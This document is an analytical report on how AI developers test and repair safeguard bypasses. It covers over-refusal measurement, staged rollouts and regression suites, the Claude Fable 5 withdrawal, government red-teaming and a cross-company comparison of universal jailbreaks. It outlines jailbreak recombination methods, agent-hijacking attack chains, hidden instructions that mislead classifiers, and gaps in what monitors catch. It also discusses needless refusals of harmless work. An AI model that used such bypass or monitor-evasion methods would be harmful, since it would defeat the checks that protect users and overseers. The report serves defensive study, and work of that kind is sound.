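A system that refuses everything would pass all the tests so far, so staff also have to test it on harmless requests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, did this for OpenAI with a test set called BioTIER. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

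OpenAI's own test found a smaller rise, from 1.1% to 2.2%. It used different prompts and ran the model without the surrounding safeguards, and either could explain the smaller rise. An average over a prepared set depends on which harmless requests its designers included. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI consulted cybersecurity advisers, who pointed to legitimate work such as reproducing crashes, sorting bug reports and checking that a patch works. Requests like these belong in the test set after a fix to cyber safeguards, because they are close to the boundary between allowed and blocked requests and many people depend on them.

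Staff can also run ordinary tasks with the safeguards at two levels, to tell whether the model fails a task because it lacks the ability or because the safeguards stop it. Under its default safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's more permissive access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI restricts exploit work on purpose, but a similar gap in debugging after a fix would be a fault.

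#### Using real traffic

Prepared test sets can't include everything that users ask, so some developers rerun past conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5, replaced the final answer with one from the new model, and used an automated system to label answers that broke its rules. It excluded conversations that contained images or other media, and those from users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI used this method to count prohibited answers, but a developer could also use it to count new refusals.

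When OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. That is accurate enough to detect a large rise in refusals but not a slight one. The method also stops after one answer, so it can't show whether the user would have rephrased the request, given up or moved to another product.

Detecting a change in a rare behavior takes a large sample. The simulation predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. In samples of 10,000 answers, those rates would give 5 and 7 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In samples of 100,000, they would give 50 and 70, and a difference that large would still arise about 8% of the time if nothing had changed.

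OpenAI treated changes with a p-value below 0.1 as significant and didn't correct for testing several categories at once. If ten categories were tested and none had changed, this threshold would produce about one false alarm on average. That is acceptable for deciding what to examine more closely, but a significant result alone isn't enough reason to undo a fix.

Automated labels can mislead too. GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor on a test of hateful content, and OpenAI traced the difference to translation requests. The text contained prohibited language, but translating it didn't break the rules. Retraining the model to raise that score would have made it worse at legitimate translation.

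Rerunning an agent's work is harder because the new model may try to change files or contact outside systems. For internal coding tasks, OpenAI built a simulator that generates plausible replies from those systems. When another model tried to tell the original record from the simulated one, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Staff can use a simulation like this to check whether a fix interrupts ordinary work without affecting real files or systems.

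Such interruptions add up over long tasks. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless steps, most chat users will never notice. In a 200-step task, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 9.5% (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity. A developer should therefore report how many tasks a fix interrupts as well as how many messages it blocks.

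### Releasing the fix in stages

A staged rollout lets staff compare users who have the fix with users who don't. If block rates, abandoned tasks or complaints rise sharply among users who have the fix, staff can reverse it. This is fairer than comparing this week with last week, when people may have been asking for different things.

During a staged rollout, the developer should assign each account to either the old or the new version. If the system instead sends each request to the new version at random 90% of the time, an attacker who repeats a prompt ten times has a 65% chance of reaching the old version at least once. With assignment by account, an attacker on the new version has to open more accounts to reach the old one. If the bypass is dangerous, the developer may still have to release the fix to everyone at once.

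Developers can keep testing safeguards during a preview period before a model becomes broadly available, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Outside bodies can also examine a fix before wider access, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did with the repair of Fable 5.

### Appeals and feedback from blocked users

After release, users are often the first to notice that a fix blocks too much. An appeal button lets them report this, and a reviewer can then correct the label and add the request to the harmless test set. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model. This helps the user immediately, and a sudden rise in retries would give staff an early warning.

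Appeals are a biased sample of blocked requests. Many people rephrase the request or leave instead of appealing, and an attacker may appeal to learn where the boundary is. Staff should therefore also review a random sample of blocked requests.

Reducing false positives can take several releases. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it might change the classifiers in response to feedback. By September, it had reduced false positives in Fable 5.1 below the level of Fable 5 at launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking.

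### Watching for renewed use of the bypass

Staff also need to watch for people who try the bypass again after the fix. They can search new traffic for the technique and record how many attempts there are, how many succeed and whether the accounts are connected. A successful attempt shows that the fix has a gap. A fall in attempts is harder to interpret, since attackers may have given up or changed the technique enough that the search misses it.

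A monitor can miss renewed use of a bypass. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of cyber cases. If real attempts were equally hard to detect, the monitor could miss about one cyber attempt in five, so a report of no renewed use could be wrong. Staff can estimate the error rate by reviewing a sample of conversations that the monitor did not flag, but the sample will need to be large if misuse is rare.

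New reports from outsiders fill some of the gaps. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme to investigate them for Astra. When a new report resembles an old bypass, staff should compare the two before treating them as unrelated, because several similar reports may mean that earlier fixes stopped only particular prompts.

### Keeping the attack in a permanent test suite

A later update can reopen a bypass that an earlier one closed. Developers train new models for many purposes at once, and resistance to old attacks can weaken as a side effect. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3% on OpenAI's test of severe biology requests, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5, while it became much less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI called this a slight safety regression, and the model has other safeguards around it, but one serious bypass could return without being noticeable in the average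 score.

Developers should keep each confirmed attack and its variants in a test suite that runs before every release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such regression tests for GPT-6 Astra. The suite should also run after changes to classifiers, thresholds and system prompts, since any of these changes can reopen a bypass even if the model itself hasn't changed.

Each time they retest, staff have to read the model's answers as well as check whether it refused. A bypass that drew a useless answer from an older model may draw a working exploit from a more capable one, so a minor finding can become serious even if the technique hasn't changed.

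The suite becomes less useful if developers train on all of it, because a new model may pass by recognising the old prompts. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some variants out of training and asking testers to write new ones from time to time. Access to the suite also needs limits, because it may contain prompts that work against older versions of the model still in service.

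## A worked case: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, took it offline on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. The US government forced the withdrawal after researchers at Amazon reported a bypass. The dispute led officials and Anthropic to explain much of what they had done, so outsiders can follow the remediation from the first report to the changes Anthropic was still making in September.

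### The release and Amazon's report

In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. At launch, Anthropic warned that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

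Anthropic didn't expect Fable 5 to resist every attack. It says government testers, private organisations and its own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal bypass. But CNAS points out that, according to Fable 5's model card, AISI had developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-turn agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if AISI's bypass worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

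The government knew about the release in advance, but it is less clear whether the government agreed to it. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), from the news site Axios, cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that it had received explicit approval. An administration official complained in the same article that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

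Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after its release and documented a way to bypass the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 June that it was unclear whether the White House had asked for these tests.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest reconstruction. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

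At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon's spokesperson did not confirm any of this, saying only that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share the details.

### The order of 12 June

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and described a "national security threat" without giving details.

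The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with officials including Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and didn't create a broader risk. The officials cited a National Security Agency (NSA) review of Amazon's findings as proof that the bypass was serious, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it.

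Ninety minutes is too short for a tested repair, since Anthropic estimates that evaluating a new classifier can take up to two hours by itself. In ninety minutes, the company could have lowered a threshold, sent more security questions to an older model, or withdrawn Fable 5. However, if Amazon had already described the bypass to Anthropic, Anthropic's staff had more to work from than the government's phone call.

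Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is informed" letter, an order telling a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Under the letter, which News Times (2026) quotes, Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. US export rules also treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The stated concern was that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

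The order didn't bar US citizens from using Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models remained available.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed these powers for models used through an API. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter of 18 June questioning the Commerce Department about this new use of export controls. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

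### Two accounts of severity

David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, mainly made the administration's public case. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious.

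A source familiar with the administration's thinking criticised Anthropic's attitude, telling Axios that the company's "position at the outset was no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both sources may be describing the same calls, because a request for more time could easily sound like a refusal to someone who had set a 90-minute deadline.

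Anthropic disputed the premise of Sacks's argument. It called the bypass narrow and said on 12 June that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found in tests that weaker models could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so in its view the bypass had not given anyone access to a cyberweapon.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Models might recognise the known flaws from training, but not the planted ones, so the tests measured more than memory. But finding either kind of flaw doesn't show that the bypass could uncover unknown flaws in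 real software, the skill that made Mythos dangerous enough to restrict.

Moussouris concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. Her conclusion calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience handling vulnerability reports. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agreed that there had been no real jailbreak but thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked.

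The public evidence favours Anthropic on the outputs in Amazon's report. It doesn't settle whether the same technique would have worked on harder targets, though the NSA's review might help answer that. The administration may have had reasons besides the bypass. According to press reports, officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in conversations about the bypass.

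Much of the primary evidence remained unpublished. In June, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and Anthropic's later account only summarises it. The government had not published its order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, although Bloomberg had obtained a copy. Officials cited the NSA's review without releasing it. The accounts also leave out which other companies called the government and whether they had found the same bypass, a different one or none.

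### The return in two stages

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick could change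 the list at any time, that Fable 5 remained restricted, and that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes sense as an access restriction, because the government could check a list of organisations but not the general public. But it has little to do with the bypass. Mythos 5's users already had permission for much of the work that Fable 5's safeguards block, so they would have gained little from bypassing them.

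Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and in return Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on future releases. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

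Fable 5 returned the next day in Anthropic's own products and API, while the company was still working to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the situation was then largely the same as before the government intervened. The main technical difference was a new classifier.

### Why Anthropic called the bypass minor

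Anthropic's explanation depends on its safety margin, the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless. It calls a bypass minor if it only gets requests inside that margin past the classifiers, and narrow but harmful if it obtains a specific harmful behaviour. On 30 June the company said that every bypass of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit this description fairly well. Anthropic treats finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk work, much of which falls inside the margin. Fable 5 had blocked this work as a precaution, and the bypass got around that block.

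The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic treats exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, whether or not another model could write the same one. The company can reasonably argue that this demonstration gave attackers nothing new, since even its small Haiku model could produce it. Moussouris describes the researchers' code as scripts for testing patches, which would make it defensive. But if the classifier was supposed to block such code, it failed, even if no harm resulted.

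### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that matched Fable 5's reported outputs in Anthropic's tests. A user may therefore get the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards stop the request. If those outputs were dangerous, as the administration maintained, the classifier did little to keep them from an attacker. The classifier is easier to justify as protection against someone using the technique on a harder target, where Fable 5 might succeed and Opus 4.8 would not.

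Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a case in the 99% figure, how many cases it tested, or how often the old safeguards had blocked the same technique. The figure applies only to the method in one report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a different technique or a determined attacker who knows about the change. It also doesn't measure how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

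CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This support is useful because CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the controls, but it is reported by Anthropic and comes without any test results. The praise also covers the old safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how much the new classifier improved them.

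Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It didn't say how often, although it had published a rate for the safeguards at launch. Programmers are among Fable 5's main users, so even a small rise could interrupt a lot of work. Without a rate, outsiders can't weigh these interruptions against the benefit of stopping the technique.

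### How Anthropic later loosened the safeguards

Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards first, in August, though they were not a response to the Amazon bypass. It had released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests suggested that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. It chose not to wait for a more precise classifier, which it estimated would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

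| Date | Cyber safeguards | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, Fable 5 released | Larger safety margin than in any earlier Anthropic release | Almost all biology queries blocked |
| 1 July, Fable 5 restored | New classifier for the reported technique, with more false positives | No change announced |
| 7 August, biology update | No change announced | About 85% fewer fallbacks |
| 1 September, Fable 5.1 released | 60% fewer false positives, and vulnerability discovery in source code allowed | Same as for Fable 5 |

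For the August update, staff rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should allow, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. The 85% figure is based on fallbacks in the company's testing, so it doesn't measure whether more harmful requests got through. Anthropic says it checked this and that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

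Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's figure of 60% fewer false positives. In its system card, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before the July classifier made false positives more common.

Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. Anthropic still blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers often don't have the source code and defenders usually do. Blocking a request to find a flaw in source code might have been part of Fable 5's safety margin in July, but in September it would be a classifier error.

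Most of what Amazon reported would therefore probably be allowed today. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 24 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities. Its automated attacker got the model to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic permits both. The attacker did not obtain a working exploit.

The looser policy doesn't seem to have made serious bypasses easier. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against both models and found them about equally robust. The attacker could call the model up to 400 times in each attempt and received feedback on what the safeguards had blocked. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions they got one by combining its help with a weaker model's. Anthropic says the weaker model supplied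 the critical steps and Fable 5.1 answered only requests its policy allows.

Anthropic has also given more defenders the benefit of Mythos without giving them direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that use is riskiest when someone can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model and far fewer ways to attempt a bypass.

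### What the withdrawal added

For more than 18 days, nobody outside Anthropic and its testers could use the reported technique, or any variant of it, on Fable 5. A classifier trained on one report can't guarantee protection against every variant. How much the withdrawal helped depends on how severe the bypass was, which is disputed. If weaker models gave the same help, the withdrawal took very little away from attackers, because those models stayed online throughout. If the technique could have enabled Mythos-level hacking, the withdrawal prevented that while Anthropic worked on a fix.

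The harms are easier to identify. Customers lost a model they had just started using, and companies in Project Glasswing lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls, because they thought these would hurt defenders without slowing attackers. Withdrawing Mythos 5 did almost nothing to contain a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, although it may have addressed the government's separate worries about foreign access.

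Adding the classifier didn't require withdrawing Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to fix many bypasses of its earlier weapons safeguards within days by adjusting classifiers. It hasn't said when it finished the classifier for Fable 5, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from engineering and how much from negotiation.

Anthropic could also have used a narrower stopgap, sending every request to find or repair security flaws to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have had worse help with security for a while, but everyone could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. This might not have satisfied officials who wanted the model withdrawn. Once they had issued an order based on nationality, the stopgap was no longer enough, because Anthropic would still have had to stop foreign users from using Fable 5 for other work.

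A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access. If that is true, a short voluntary pause of Fable 5 might have spared Mythos 5 and left Anthropic more control over the timetable. But the company had reason to resist, because pausing a model over a finding it considered harmless would have made it harder to refuse the next such request.

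The clearest benefit of the withdrawal was that CAISI could examine the new safeguards before the public could attack them. CAISI could have tested a private copy while the old version stayed online, but the reported technique might have kept working during the test. Preventing that could justify taking a model offline if the bypass could unlock Mythos-level hacking, but the public evidence doesn't show that this bypass could.

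## What the public record shows about how developers choose

The Fable 5 case is well documented, but a government chose the first measure, so the case is weak evidence of what developers do on their own. Better evidence comes from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic let government testers attack their safeguards and then described the changes they had made.

### ChatGPT Agent and the government testers

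OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It could browse the web, run code and act on websites where the user was logged in, so a flaw could do more damage than one in an ordinary chatbot.

CAISI had early access to OpenAI's agent and later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security flaws that CAISI found. Under certain conditions, they could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

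That speed is weak evidence of how fast a developer can fix an ordinary jailbreak. Part of the attack chain consisted of conventional software flaws, which engineers can correct in code, and removing one step may stop an attack that needs every step. OpenAI doesn't say which part it changed or whether CAISI repeated the attack afterwards.

In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began looking for universal bypasses of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting with an older model, o3, and an early version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, it found seven that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on the day of release, reports that the company had patched all seven and would share the updated system with AISI for further testing. OpenAI therefore released ChatGPT Agent before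 at least some of that retesting had taken place.

By September, AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI had responded by making engineering changes to the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and training its classifiers further. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier wouldn't have fixed these flaws, because the classifier never received the content.

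According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Testers could still find universal bypasses near the end of testing, but doing so required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI, and it argues that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

A separate test gives this argument some support. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned every active tester. However, bans offer less protection once a finished technique has spread.

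OpenAI also hired 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. According to OpenAI, it either patched each one before release or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The card doesn't give the number in each group. Reclassifying an answer as permitted can be the right decision, particularly in biology, but it closes a report without changing the system.

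The same card reports that testers flagged 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about safe biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model that checks biology conversations caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones, but only 64.7% of the conversations it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more misuse. It gave no comparable figures from before the patches, so outsiders can't tell how many of the false alarms the patches added.

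### Anthropic's changes after similar testing

Anthropic published its account on the same day as OpenAI, 12 September 2025. Anthropic had given CAISI and AISI several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers protecting models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers could see the classifiers' scores and compare models with full, partial and no protection. They were in daily contact with Anthropic's staff at critical times.

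Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repairs of very different sizes. The company patched a weakness that let hidden instructions mislead its classifiers, improved its detection of disguised requests, and adjusted its filters after testers designed attacks around its specific defences. An automated system also found a universal bypass by improving a weaker attack step by step. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its safeguards when it published the account.

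After one universal bypass, Anthropic decided that patching the individual attack wasn't enough and restructured its safeguards to address the underlying class of weakness. This is a rare public example of a developer saying it rejected a narrow fix. Anthropic's 2025 post doesn't name the new design, though the exchange classifier that the company described four months later would suit that purpose.

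The post also doesn't give a repair time for any of these findings or specify which came after release. UK AISI confirmed on its site that it had worked with both companies and referred readers to their posts for details.

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer consents. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI didn't get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026, although it had worked closely with Anthropic a year earlier. AISI could still find flaws after the release, but too late for them to be fixed before people used the model.

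### The documented cases side by side

The table covers bypasses and closely related attacks. It leaves out OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and the limits on Grok's image editor, because nobody had to bypass a safeguard in either case.

| Case | Found by | Before or after release | Measure taken | Time to fix | Who checked the fix | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, takeover flaws (2025) | CAISI | After | Unknown | Within one business day | Unknown | Unknown |
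| ChatGPT Agent, seven universal biology bypasses (2025) | AISI | Before | Patches to the safeguards | Unknown | Unknown for each patch; AISI judged the whole system stronger | False alarms, but no figure for those the patches caused |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, several bypasses (2025) | CAISI and AISI | Both | Patches, better detection and one redesign | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok, universal bypass (2025) | Barton-Cooper | After | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
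| ChatGPT Atlas, hidden instructions (2025) | OpenAI | After | Retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5, universal cyber bypass (2026) | AISI | Before | Several safeguard updates | Unknown | AISI tried but couldn't verify the final version | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5, narrow cyber bypass (2026) | Amazon | After | Withdrawal under a government order, then a new classifier | 19 days from withdrawal to return | Anthropic and CAISI | Lost access, and more false positives in coding |
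| GPT-5.6, universal cyber bypasses (2026) | AISI | Before | Mitigations for the specific attacks | Unknown | Unknown; AISI expected to find similar bypasses | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, many universal bypasses (2026) | FAR.AI | After | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only two of the nine cases have a known remediation time, and the two times aren't comparable enough to average. OpenAI took one business day to repair a flaw, while Anthropic's 19 days included negotiations with the government.

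Information about side effects is even harder to find. Developers publish rates of needless refusal for whole models, but in none of these cases did the developer publish the rate immediately before and after the fix. Without those figures, it's impossible to say whether developers generally prefer fixes that harmless users won't notice or simply don't mention the side effects.

### What developers say they will do

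OpenAI has published the clearest sequence of steps. Under the rapid remediation protocol in the ChatGPT Agent card, a dedicated team receives reports from the company's biology bounty, social media monitoring and searches of its own traffic. The team may check that the bypass is reproducible and that the automated systems missed it, then patch those systems, update the policy and safety tests, and decide whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI says the protocol "appropriately patches all universal jailbreaks", but gives no deadline.

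OpenAI's more recent documents are mainly about incidents, which overlap only partly with bypasses. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the handling of "critical safety incidents" into detection and triage, then investigation, mitigation and response, and finally external reporting. OpenAI says it wrote the framework to address specific legal obligations, and that its internal practices go beyond them. The team that repairs a jailbreak may therefore follow internal rules that the framework leaves out.

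On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and a new internal process for reporting problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents concerned misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, so they don't show how OpenAI handles users who get around its safeguards. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers both misuse and misalignment. It describes incident response and disclosure as part of a wider system that includes sandboxes for research models, close internal monitoring, and protections for models in public use.

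Anthropic has come closest to setting a deadline for repairs, but it only forecast that many repairs to its weapons safeguards would take 1–10 days. It also promised immediate mitigations for the most severe cyber jailbreaks, which sets a time for starting the work but not for finishing it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have. A developer can repair bypasses without inviting outsiders to report them, and Google has published detailed research on training Gemini to resist hidden instructions. However, none of the three companies has published a response time that a researcher reporting a jailbreak could hold it to. The same is largely true of OpenAI and Anthropic, since developers currently set their own timetables.

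The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite, graded developers on risk assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades measure how well companies look for risks, including how much they involve outsiders, so they are only indirect evidence about repairs. Still, a company that doesn't look for bypasses will presumably fix fewer of them.

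### How safeguards differ between companies and subjects

In its July 2026 comparison, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four companies' models under the same conditions. The results are more informative than published policies, which don't show how well the resulting safeguards work.

The researchers broke publicly known jailbreaks into components and randomly recombined these into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The researchers first tested each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects, and kept only those that succeeded on at least half of a subject's requests. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 requests and then on the full 72. They counted an attack as universal for a subject if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of the 72.

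| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random attacks | Universal bypasses among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's choices succeeded far more often than random ones, but mostly with the same pairings of model and subject. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five subjects, the rankings by random and expert success rate were very similar, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks more effective against weak points that random search had already exposed. SpaceXAI and Google could therefore have found most of these weak points with cheap automated tests of their own.

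Safeguards also vary within a single product, even between cyber and biology, the two subjects that developers guard most heavily. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a universal cyber bypass for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost about $24, while the researchers found none for biology.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. When the researchers checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 attempts, it had missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% of those in cyber. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall below the 75% needed to count as universal, while one that worked on every cyber request would score about 89% and pass. The fall from ten universal biology bypasses on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5 is better evidence, since the same kind of judge scored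 both versions.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol need similarly careful interpretation. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries, and the test didn't penalise needless refusals. FAR.AI also found no universal bypasses in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 in this test, although AISI had found one in six hours. The test also left out adaptive methods, which a determined attacker would use.

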